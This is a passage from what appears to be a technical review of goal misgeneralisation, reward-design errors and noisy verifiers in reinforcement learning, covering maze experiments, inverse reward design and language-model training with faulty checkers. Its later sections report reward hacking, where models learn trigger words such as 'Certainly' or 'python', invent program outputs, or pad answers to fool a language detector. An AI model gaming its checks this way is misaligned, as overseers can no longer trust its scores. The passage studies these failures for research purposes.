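The researchers demonstrated this dependence with a mouse that had to find cheese, which usually lay on a dish. They varied the dish's prominence by repeating its position in several layers of the agent's input. With one layer for the dish and one for the cheese, even ordinary training often led to the right goal when distinguishing levels were rare. With more layers for the dish, ordinary training went wrong much more readily, and the main experiments used six. A developer therefore can't use a threshold from one game to determine what share of distinguishing levels another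 system will need.

### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who knows the proxy goal can add more distinguishing levels, but a proxy that nobody has thought of is harder to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an automatic search that uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the current policy's score. A mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 if the cheese is there and 1 if the cheese is somewhere else within reach. The search can therefore find distinguishing levels without a description of the proxy.

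The approach trains a policy against an *adversary*, a program that selects training levels. The adversary picks the mixture of levels on which the policy has the highest average regret. The policy then learns to reduce its regret on that mixture, and the adversary picks again. The aim is a *minimax regret* policy, one whose regret on its worst mixture of levels is as low as possible.

In the numerical example, the corner policy loses only 0.01 for ignoring the cheese on the ordinary training mixture. Against an adversary that can choose only distinguishing mazes, it loses 1, a hundred times as much, even though the same mazes were available in ordinary training.

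Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum scores within ε of the best possible average on every mixture of levels, however different from the training mixture.

1. The policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle behave perfectly in each one. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on its worst mixture.
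3. Its regret on any other mixture cannot be higher than on the worst one.

Conversely, a policy that scores within ε of the best on every mixture must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum. Anyone who wants this robustness is therefore looking for a minimax regret policy, whatever training method they use.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also weakens if the policy can't observe everything relevant about a level. If two levels look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can avoid regret on both, and the adversary may concentrate on this pair. Training then doesn't reward the policy for improving on other levels once its regret there is lower than on the pair.

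Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary pick the levels where the policy scored worst, but it filled its collection with unsolvable mazes. In the corner game, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels in the collection were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The policies learned almost nothing, even in easy levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible score on an impossible level is 0, so a policy that scores 0 there has zero regret.

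### What the regret methods achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the policies on distinguishing levels.

The researchers compared two regret-based methods with a baseline, *domain randomisation*, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. *Prioritised level replay* also draws random levels, but it stores those with the highest regret and trains the policy only on the stored ones. *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited copies if their regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting position but could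 not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need the best possible score in a level to calculate regret. One version of each method computed it exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The other used the highest score the policy had ever achieved in that level.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels | Regret-based methods |
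|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Most succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share with exact regret, but did worse than random levels with estimated regret |

The 10% figures are well above the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun. They also show that the absolute number of distinguishing levels matters little. A run in the corner game lasted 200 million steps, with up to 128 steps per maze, so it drew about 1.6 million random mazes. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of them, or roughly 16,000 mazes, the mouse still learned to go to the corner.

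ACCEL with exact regrets still worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. By the same calculation, a run in the corner game would have drawn only about 16 such mazes. ACCEL presumably succeeded mainly because its editing turned a few useful mazes into many similar ones.

Longer training could not replace this search. In the dish game with a share of 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped going wrong after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best average and reduce ε. But at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as reliable as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long per run because they also had to play levels to measure regret, but this adds much less time than training for seven times as many steps.

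Neither method could find distinguishing levels if the training mixture had none and the edits couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The developer then no longer has to include such levels, but still has to anticipate, to some extent, which feature matters so that the editor can change it. Some of the better policies also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

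The failure with keys and chests came from poor estimates of regret. Distinguishing levels in this game have ten keys and only three chests, and an agent rarely opens the chests quickly by luck. Suppose the best possible score is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and now averages 1. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards the level when the agent most needs it. The bad estimates hurt ACCEL more than prioritised level replay, apparently because ACCEL had more freedom to choose levels and so followed the estimates further.

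This weakness matters outside mazes, where exact regrets are seldom available. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may never have scored well in the levels that would reveal the problem, so its past scores can make those levels look unimportant.

### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

All these results depend on Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumption that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This holds in their games because the program gives a point for cheese wherever the cheese is. The assumption is less safe elsewhere, since designers write rewards with ordinary cases in mind and can easily miss a mistake that shows up in one level in a thousand.

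Suppose a programmer working on CoinRun knew that the coin was always at the end of the level and wrote the reward as "10 points for reaching the end of the level". In the original levels, this would give exactly the same scores as a reward for getting the coin. If a colleague then moved the coin in 2% of the levels, the agent would still get 10 points in those levels for ignoring the coin and going to the end.

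The researchers did not test regret-based methods with faulty rewards, so what follows is an inference from how the methods work. The adversary must calculate regret from the reward signal because it has no access to the intended reward. The theorem therefore guarantees a nearly perfect score on the signal in every level, including those where the signal is wrong. A policy that fetches the coin despite the faulty reward would have high regret in the 2% of levels with a moved coin. The adversary would pick those levels repeatedly until the policy stopped fetching the coin. Under random sampling, the same policy would lose at most 2% of the available reward, so training might well not change it.

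The outcome is less obvious if the reward is wrong in only some of the distinguishing levels. Suppose 10% of levels are distinguishing, and the reward is right in four-fifths of them (8% of all levels) and wrong in the rest (2%). In each distinguishing level, the behaviour the reward favours scores 1 and the other behaviour scores 0.

If the policy can tell which levels have the faulty reward, minimax regret favours pursuing the intended goal in the 8% where the reward is right and the proxy in the 2% where it is wrong, so the policy learns to exploit rare errors very well. If it can't tell them apart, it has to treat all the levels that distinguish the two goals alike. If it pursues the intended goal with probability p, its regret is 1 − p where the reward is right and p where the reward is wrong. The larger of the two is lowest when p is one half, so the minimax regret policy pursues the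 intended goal and the proxy with equal probability.

A policy that maximises average reward would choose the intended goal every time, because correct levels outnumber faulty ones by four to one. Minimax regret does not depend on this ratio, so in theory the result would be the same if the reward were wrong in one level in a million, although practical methods might never come across that level.

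The two uses of variety therefore conflict. Averaging cancels a reward error because correct scores outnumber it. Minimax regret finds a neglected goal by ignoring how often levels occur, so it loses that protection. Which is better for a given system depends on whether its rare levels mostly teach something the common levels don't or mostly contain faulty rewards.

Even random errors, which have little effect on an average, could distort the estimated version of regret. Suppose the mouse cannot reach the cheese in a maze, but a faulty program awards a point in 1% of attempts anyway. After the first undeserved point, the highest score on record is 1, while the mouse's average is about 0.01. The estimated regret is therefore 0.99 and will stay near that level, although there is nothing to learn. The regret-based methods in the experiments quickly dropped mazes with unreachable cheese, but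 with this small error rate they would tend to keep them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty. Shah and colleagues describe a related approach, in which several models are trained to fit the same data and a person decides what to do whenever the models' choices differ. In CoinRun, the person would decide when one model heads for the coin and another for the end of the level. This would work only if at least one model had learned to pursue the coin, and a system that acted only on unanimous agreement might need human help too often to be useful.

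## A separate reward function for each environment

The CoinRun reward for reaching the end of the level fails only in levels that its programmer did not have in mind. Some robotics researchers have built a method on this pattern. They treat a written reward as good evidence of what its designer wants in the environment the designer was thinking of, and as weak evidence for any other environment. If designers write several such rewards, each for a different environment, a program can try to infer the intended reward from all of them. The method deliberately combines the errors from different environments before any training on the inferred reward.

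### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward and checks it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight through if it follows her reward literally, because the reward has no penalty for lava. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

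The method, *inverse reward design*, rests on one assumption: designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own intentions, in the environment they are writing for. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass crossed. Let w be the intended weights, v the written weights and M the environment. Let φ(v, M) be the average total of each feature when the robot follows v in M. The likelihood of the written reward is then

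P(v | w, M) = exp(β · w·φ(v, M)) / Z(w)

The product w·φ(v, M) is the intended reward that the robot earns by following the written one. The number β describes the designer's skill. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that leads to the best behaviour. Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all the rewards she might have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

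P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of the weights w. The written weights affect the result only through the robot's behaviour in M. A badly wrong weight therefore does no harm if the robot still behaves well in M, and a weight that doesn't affect its behaviour there stays uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot drew a sample of plausible intended weights and planned for the worst of them, which kept it away from terrain of unknown value. It reliably avoided lava when it had a direct indicator of each terrain type, but did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that were valuable, such as a pot of gold. The researchers generated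 the written rewards with a program, so we can't learn from these experiments what mistakes real designers make.

### Writing one reward at a time

Designers usually search by trial and error for a single reward that works in all their training environments. When *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their rewards, all eight groups that replied said they had adjusted a weighted sum, or its features, until the policy looked satisfactory. A change that corrects the behaviour in one environment can easily break it in another.

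Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. A program then multiplies the likelihoods of the N written rewards:

P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) · P(v₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(v_N | w, M_N)

Intended weights that explain all the written rewards fairly well get a higher probability than weights that explain one perfectly and the others badly. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution over weights.

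In the first user study, 30 people recruited online set penalties for different terrains by moving sliders. They did this for five grid maps, once with a separate reward for each map and once with a single reward for all five. The researchers showed them the path the robot should take, and later measured the regret of the resulting rewards on 100 new maps. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one, led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and received 84.6% higher ratings for ease of use. Separate rewards still led to less regret when the researchers applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards too, so the inference alone doesn't explain the advantage.

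Three further studies, with 80 people each, varied the grid maps to find out when the method works. The average savings were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method helped least in these conditions:

- If few slider settings produced the right path in each map, the reduction in regret was no longer statistically significant.
- If every map contained all five terrain types, or only two of them, separate and joint design did about equally well.
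- With three, seven or nine maps instead of five, the time saved was not significant, though regret was still lower.

The method therefore suits problems that split into easy parts. But easy maps are less informative, because many different weights produce the right path in them. Regret on new maps was higher after training on such maps. Several maps can make up for this if each rules out different weights. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves.

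The user studies provide limited evidence about reward errors. The participants could see the right path, so they couldn't misunderstand what the robot was supposed to do, only fail to find weights that produced it. A designer who has the wrong behaviour in mind may make the same mistake in every environment, which would change the result of the multiplication.

### Different mistakes and repeated mistakes

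Suppose a delivery robot works in gardens, where the only two features that matter are the minutes a trip takes and the number of lawns the robot crosses. The intended reward is −1 per minute and −3 per lawn. There are three gardens, each with a short route (2 minutes, two lawns), a middle route (4 minutes, one lawn) and a long route (8 minutes, no lawns). The middle route is best, with an intended reward of −7, compared with −8 for each of the others.

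The program that combines the written rewards knows that a minute costs 1, but not what a lawn costs. It considers penalties of 1, 3 and 5 per lawn, which it treats as equally likely at first. It sets β to 1 and assumes that the designer chooses between three written rewards, one leading to each route. The likelihood formula then gives these probabilities for the route that results from a written reward:

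| Intended penalty per lawn | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

Now suppose each written reward has a different mistake. In the first garden, the designer sets the lawn penalty to 1 instead of 3, and the robot takes the short route. In the second, she sets the penalty per minute to 0.5 instead of 1, and the robot takes the long route. In the third, she sets the lawn penalty to 3.5, but the robot still takes the middle route. For an intended penalty of 3, the product of the likelihoods is 21% × 21% × 58%, or about 2.6%. For penalties of 1 and 5, it is about 0.25% each. The program therefore gives the right penalty a probability of 84%, and the average penalty is exactly 3. A robot that plans with this average ranks the routes correctly despite the three mistakes.

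If the designer instead sets the lawn penalty to 1 in all three gardens, the robot takes the short route every time. The program assigns the wrong penalty a probability of 76% after one garden, 92% after two and 97.5% after three. After ten gardens, the right penalty has a probability of about 1 in 200,000, because the program cannot distinguish a mistake the designer repeats from a penalty she intends.

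Some shared mistakes are less harmful. Suppose the designer forgets about ponds, and none of the training gardens has one. Every possible pond penalty explains the written rewards equally well, so the program stays as uncertain about ponds as it was at the start. A robot that plans for the worst case will avoid ponds, as in the lava experiments, but a robot that plans with the average, as in Ratner and colleagues' studies, ignores this uncertainty and may drive into a pond. The program becomes confident in a shared mistake only if the mistake changes the robot's behaviour in the training environments and the designer doesn't correct it.

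### Whether designers' mistakes are independent

The multiplication is valid only if the written rewards are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given the intended reward, each one depends on its own environment and not on the other written rewards. Ratner and colleagues call this assumption a reasonable simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer implicitly assumes independent errors, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

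This assumption is much like the case r = 0 in the variance formula, but violating it has a worse consequence here. When errors are correlated, a plain average stops improving, whereas multiplying the likelihoods keeps increasing the program's certainty, because each repetition counts as new evidence. If the program accounted for the designer having copied her first reward into the other two gardens, it would count that reward once and stay at 76%.

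Some evidence suggests that designers repeat mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each situation. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, so rewards written this way can favour the wrong behaviour. For example, hitting a target in CoastRunners looks harmless by itself, but not when the boat can do it forever. An expert with this habit would probably bring it to every environment they write rewards for.

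Language models now write many reward functions, so the same question applies to them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several candidate rewards, trains a policy on each and revises the most promising. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. A single model's mistakes can therefore differ a good deal even within one task. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine its rewards, but all eight could still share misunderstandings.

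These systems often keep the best candidate instead of combining several. Some choose it by the benchmark's score, so the selection doesn't correct errors in that score. On two tasks that required a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

### Methods that relax the assumption

If researchers know how designers go wrong, they can build the bias into the likelihood. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows in simulations that using the wrong model of a person does far more damage than the person's irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they consider. A program that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them.

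*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more reassuring. Under several simulated biases, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. The two results are compatible because this one concerns small errors, and wrongly assuming that a designer's mistakes are independent is not a small error when the designer makes the same mistake in every environment.

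Another approach is to be less confident when written rewards conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. One program infers what she wants from her words and another from her choices, and each assigns a high probability to its answer. Multiplying the likelihoods makes every possible intention very improbable, and the result after rescaling is likely to be meaningless. The paper's alternative spreads the probability over rewards that lead to mixtures of the two behaviours. It proves that, judged by the intended reward, none of these rewards does worse than the worse of the two originals.

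That helps when the two original rewards disagree, but not when they share a mistake. If both lead to the same behaviour on some feature, so does every reward in the spread, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the behaviour is undesirable. A more cautious variant also considers rewards that mix weights from the two originals. In a toy kitchen, one reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The first method made dough, which can be used for cake or toast, while the variant left the flour alone in case pasta was the right choice. But if both originals give a feature the same wrong weight, every mixture has that weight too.

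*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards, those sufficiently correlated with the intended reward, instead of separately written ones. This avoids the independence assumption, but someone still has to judge how strong the correlation is without being able to compute the intended reward.

The remaining option is to ask the designer for evidence that might reveal the mistake. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking assistant whose user dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them, because the assistant never wrongly picked one in training. The method has her choose between two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals a preference missing from her original reward.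 In simulations, after as few as five questions with small sets of options like this, the method led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program proposes new environments, chosen so that it learns as much as possible from the designer's next reward. Like the regret-based search for game levels, this tends to find situations where the current reward fails. The method was tested with 14 robotics experts, who wrote rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Rewards written for the proposed environments caused fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards written for random or especially crowded traffic scenes.

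Their calculation still treats each new reward as independent of the earlier ones, even when the new reward must also work in the old environments and the designer may have just revised her last attempt. A new environment helps if it makes her notice the mistake. But if the designer in the garden example saw a fourth garden and again set the lawn penalty to 1, the program's confidence in that penalty would rise from 97.5% to 99.3%.

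## Random and triggerable errors in automatically checked maths and code

Researchers can seldom measure the errors in a hand-written reward, but this is easier in arithmetic, because a program can compute the right answer. Researchers can start with an accurate checker, add errors of a chosen kind and see what a language model learns. These experiments are highly relevant to averaging, because a training run covers thousands of separate questions and the checker may be wrong about only some of them.

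### From verdicts to a learning signal

Once a checker has scored a group of responses to one question, the training algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy writes four responses and only one is right, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The best-known version of this method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

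If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens when all four are right, or when all four are wrong and the checker rejects them. It also happens when the checker accepts four wrong responses, so a policy whose wrong responses always pass gets no further training towards accuracy.

### How random errors shrink the signal

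Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting 10% of wrong responses and rejecting 30% of right ones. Right responses then earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is 0.6, whereas an accurate checker would give a gap of 1. In general, right responses earn 1 minus the false-negative rate and wrong ones earn the false-positive rate, so the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

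Subtracting the group mean preserves this gap. If a share p of the responses is right, the group mean is 0.1 + 0.6p on average. A right response is then 0.7 − (0.1 + 0.6p) = 0.6(1 − p) above the mean, and a wrong one is 0.6p below it. With an accurate checker, these distances would be 1 − p and p. The errors multiply both distances by J but leave right responses ahead of wrong ones, so the policy should learn the same thing more slowly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove more generally that the reward signal equals, on average, J times the correct reward plus a constant, which cancels when the group mean is subtracted.

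Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat. With these error rates and a large group, the signal shrinks to 61% of its normal size on questions the policy gets right half the time, and to 49% on questions it gets right one time in ten.

A theoretical analysis covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey predicts that a policy learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and collapses if J is negative. Experiments on code generation broadly matched this prediction, but the policy's score also depended on which type of error was more common. At a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were accurate.

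Existing checkers have a J well above zero. Cai and colleagues measured two of them on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. A checker that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50. If these errors were random, a policy could learn from either checker. But the derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for every question and response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate this assumption, for instance when certain phrases make a false positive more likely.

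### Flipping rewards on purpose

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. In some runs they picked questions at random and flipped the reward for every response to them, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. They used an older algorithm that uses a critic's predictions instead of the group mean.

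The model started at about 5% on MATH-500. It peaked at 75.85% with accurate rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Training failed at 50%, as the formula predicts, because J is then zero. A smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters also learned with 40% flipped, though more slowly. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model similar in size to the first, fell to zero with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

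Lv and colleagues did not flip the rewards of single responses, because they expected this only to slow learning. However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that two models trained on programming problems with 10% of rewards flipped scored lower when single responses were flipped than when whole groups were. Gupta and Joshi found that single flips lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

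The way GRPO scores a group may explain this. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy, and all eight of its responses are wrong. Flipping the rewards for the whole group gives every response a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. If the checker instead flips each reward with a probability of 10%, it rewards at least one wrong response in 57% of such groups, and the policy then learns to imitate a wrong response picked by chance.

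Random errors can also lower the final score when training has a fixed length. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and no limit on the size of individual updates. In these experiments, random flips lowered the score by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the drop came from the training set-up.

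### Averaging across questions

Of these designs, flipping the rewards for a whole question comes closest to testing whether errors cancel across tasks. Every response to a flipped question earns the wrong reward, so the error is persistent as well as idiosyncratic, and only the rewards from other questions can outweigh it.

Lv and colleagues updated the policy on 128 questions at a time, so random errors partly average out within each batch. If rewards are flipped at random for 40% of questions and all questions count equally, flipped questions outnumber the others in fewer than 1 batch in 100, so nearly every update favours right answers. At 50%, they outnumber the others in almost half the batches. At 30% they practically never do, so such majorities cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's failure.

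The published curves cover 150 steps, which would use at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so the policy should have trained on each problem at most once. It therefore had no chance to learn which problems had flipped rewards and treat them as local exceptions. The results may not carry over to longer runs, where a policy can learn these exceptions by training on the same flawed tasks many times.

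In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse fixed random errors in preference optimisation, a related kind of training in which a model learns from pairs of responses where a person, rather than an automatic checker, has marked the better one. They assume that every mark has the same probability of being wrong and that wrong marks are never corrected during training. They prove that the model can still judge new pairs almost perfectly if that probability is below one half by at least a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 makes the margin about seven times smaller. The proof requires that the two kinds of example be easy to tell apart and that training stop after a limited number of steps, before the model can fit each wrong mark individually.

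### Whether averaging explains the results

The Qwen models' high scores are weaker evidence that random errors average out than they look. Lv and colleagues suspected that a response with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does little harm. To test this, they rewarded the model for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that" and "therefore", without checking its answers. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than 2 points below the run with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Its accuracy later fell because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

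So a reward with no information about correctness produced most of the improvement. Other researchers have found something similar with completely random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, these raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama or OLMo2 models and sometimes harmed them. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for under 4%.

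Averaging probably still helped, since Lv and colleagues' run failed once they flipped the rewards for half of the questions. The Qwen models may have needed only a weak reward signal because they already had most of the skill. If so, Llama-3.1-8B had more to learn from the rewards and was therefore less tolerant of errors in them. Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models that already reason well.

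### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced. An earlier group had used such a dataset to argue that models can learn from entirely wrong keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked it with a stronger model and by hand, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

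The two findings are closer than the papers' titles suggest. With half of the answer keys wrong, the MATH-500 score fell by a little over 3 points. Lv and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. The models and algorithms differed, but the disagreement is partly about whether such a drop counts as small.

The errors also differ in which wrong responses they reward. A flipped question rewards all of them and has a J of −1, while a wrong key rewards only those that match it. If 20% of the policy's wrong responses to a question match the wrong key, the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 1, so J is −0.2. If half of the keys are wrong in this way and the rest are right, J averages 0.4 and the policy can still learn, but if half of the questions are flipped, J averages zero. That would explain why training tolerated 50% wrong keys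 but failed with 50% flipped questions.

Unlike random flips, these wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes. A model that misunderstands something will probably make the same mistake on many questions, so keys taken from its answers reward that mistake repeatedly, and the errors are partly shared. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The loss over five tests grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. When all the keys were wrong and the model had several tries at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than it had before training. Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to training reinforcing the model's existing flaws.

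They tried several published algorithms meant to cope with noisy rewards, including one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO. They also studied human mistakes in a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries. In a sample of 600 pairs, 62% needed correcting. Five models trained on the original pairs were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

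### Rewarding a word

A policy can do little to provoke any of these errors. Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with triggerable ones in a setting where they controlled both. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, in sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated 32,000 different sums for each run, so the models could not have memorised the answers. For training, the researchers changed an accurate checker by one rule at a time. They then tested the models on 500 new sums using an accurate checker.

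| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
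| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Triggerable false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy could learn to avoid triggering them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every response written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at the maths problems.

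Triggerable false positives led to worse outcomes. With near misses and with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued well below its normal level, and with "python" it collapsed. In the near-miss runs, almost every response earned a reward after about 50 steps, so the advantages were close to zero and the model had little left to learn from.

The two words had different effects because they led the models to write different kinds of answer. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly, whereas a model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a computer program and then made up its output. In the example above, the "python" model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

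At the start of training, an ordinary response was right about one time in five and earned 0.2 on average. A response with the trigger word always earned 1, so both policies quickly learned to use their word. After that, getting more answers right would have earned either policy little extra reward. The policy that learned "Certainly" kept its existing skill, while "python" replaced that skill in the other policy.

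The initial number of errors poorly predicted the damage. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides. But the policies ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

A false positive also has to be easy to trigger. In another set of runs, the checker accepted any response whose length was within a certain range. The policies had trouble hitting the range reliably, and most runs were only delayed. In a further test, a model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

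### Which triggers take over

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage of the responses that contain it. They used responses from the model before training and calculated each one's advantage with the accurate checker. If half of all responses are right, a right one has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 60% of the responses containing a phrase are right, that phrase then has a conditional advantage of 0.2.

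They chose about 60 three-word phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one policy for each, with that phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
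| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they accompany correct work and spread along with it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, as when a policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Rarer triggers with a negative conditional advantage disappeared, and training went on almost as if the checker were accurate.

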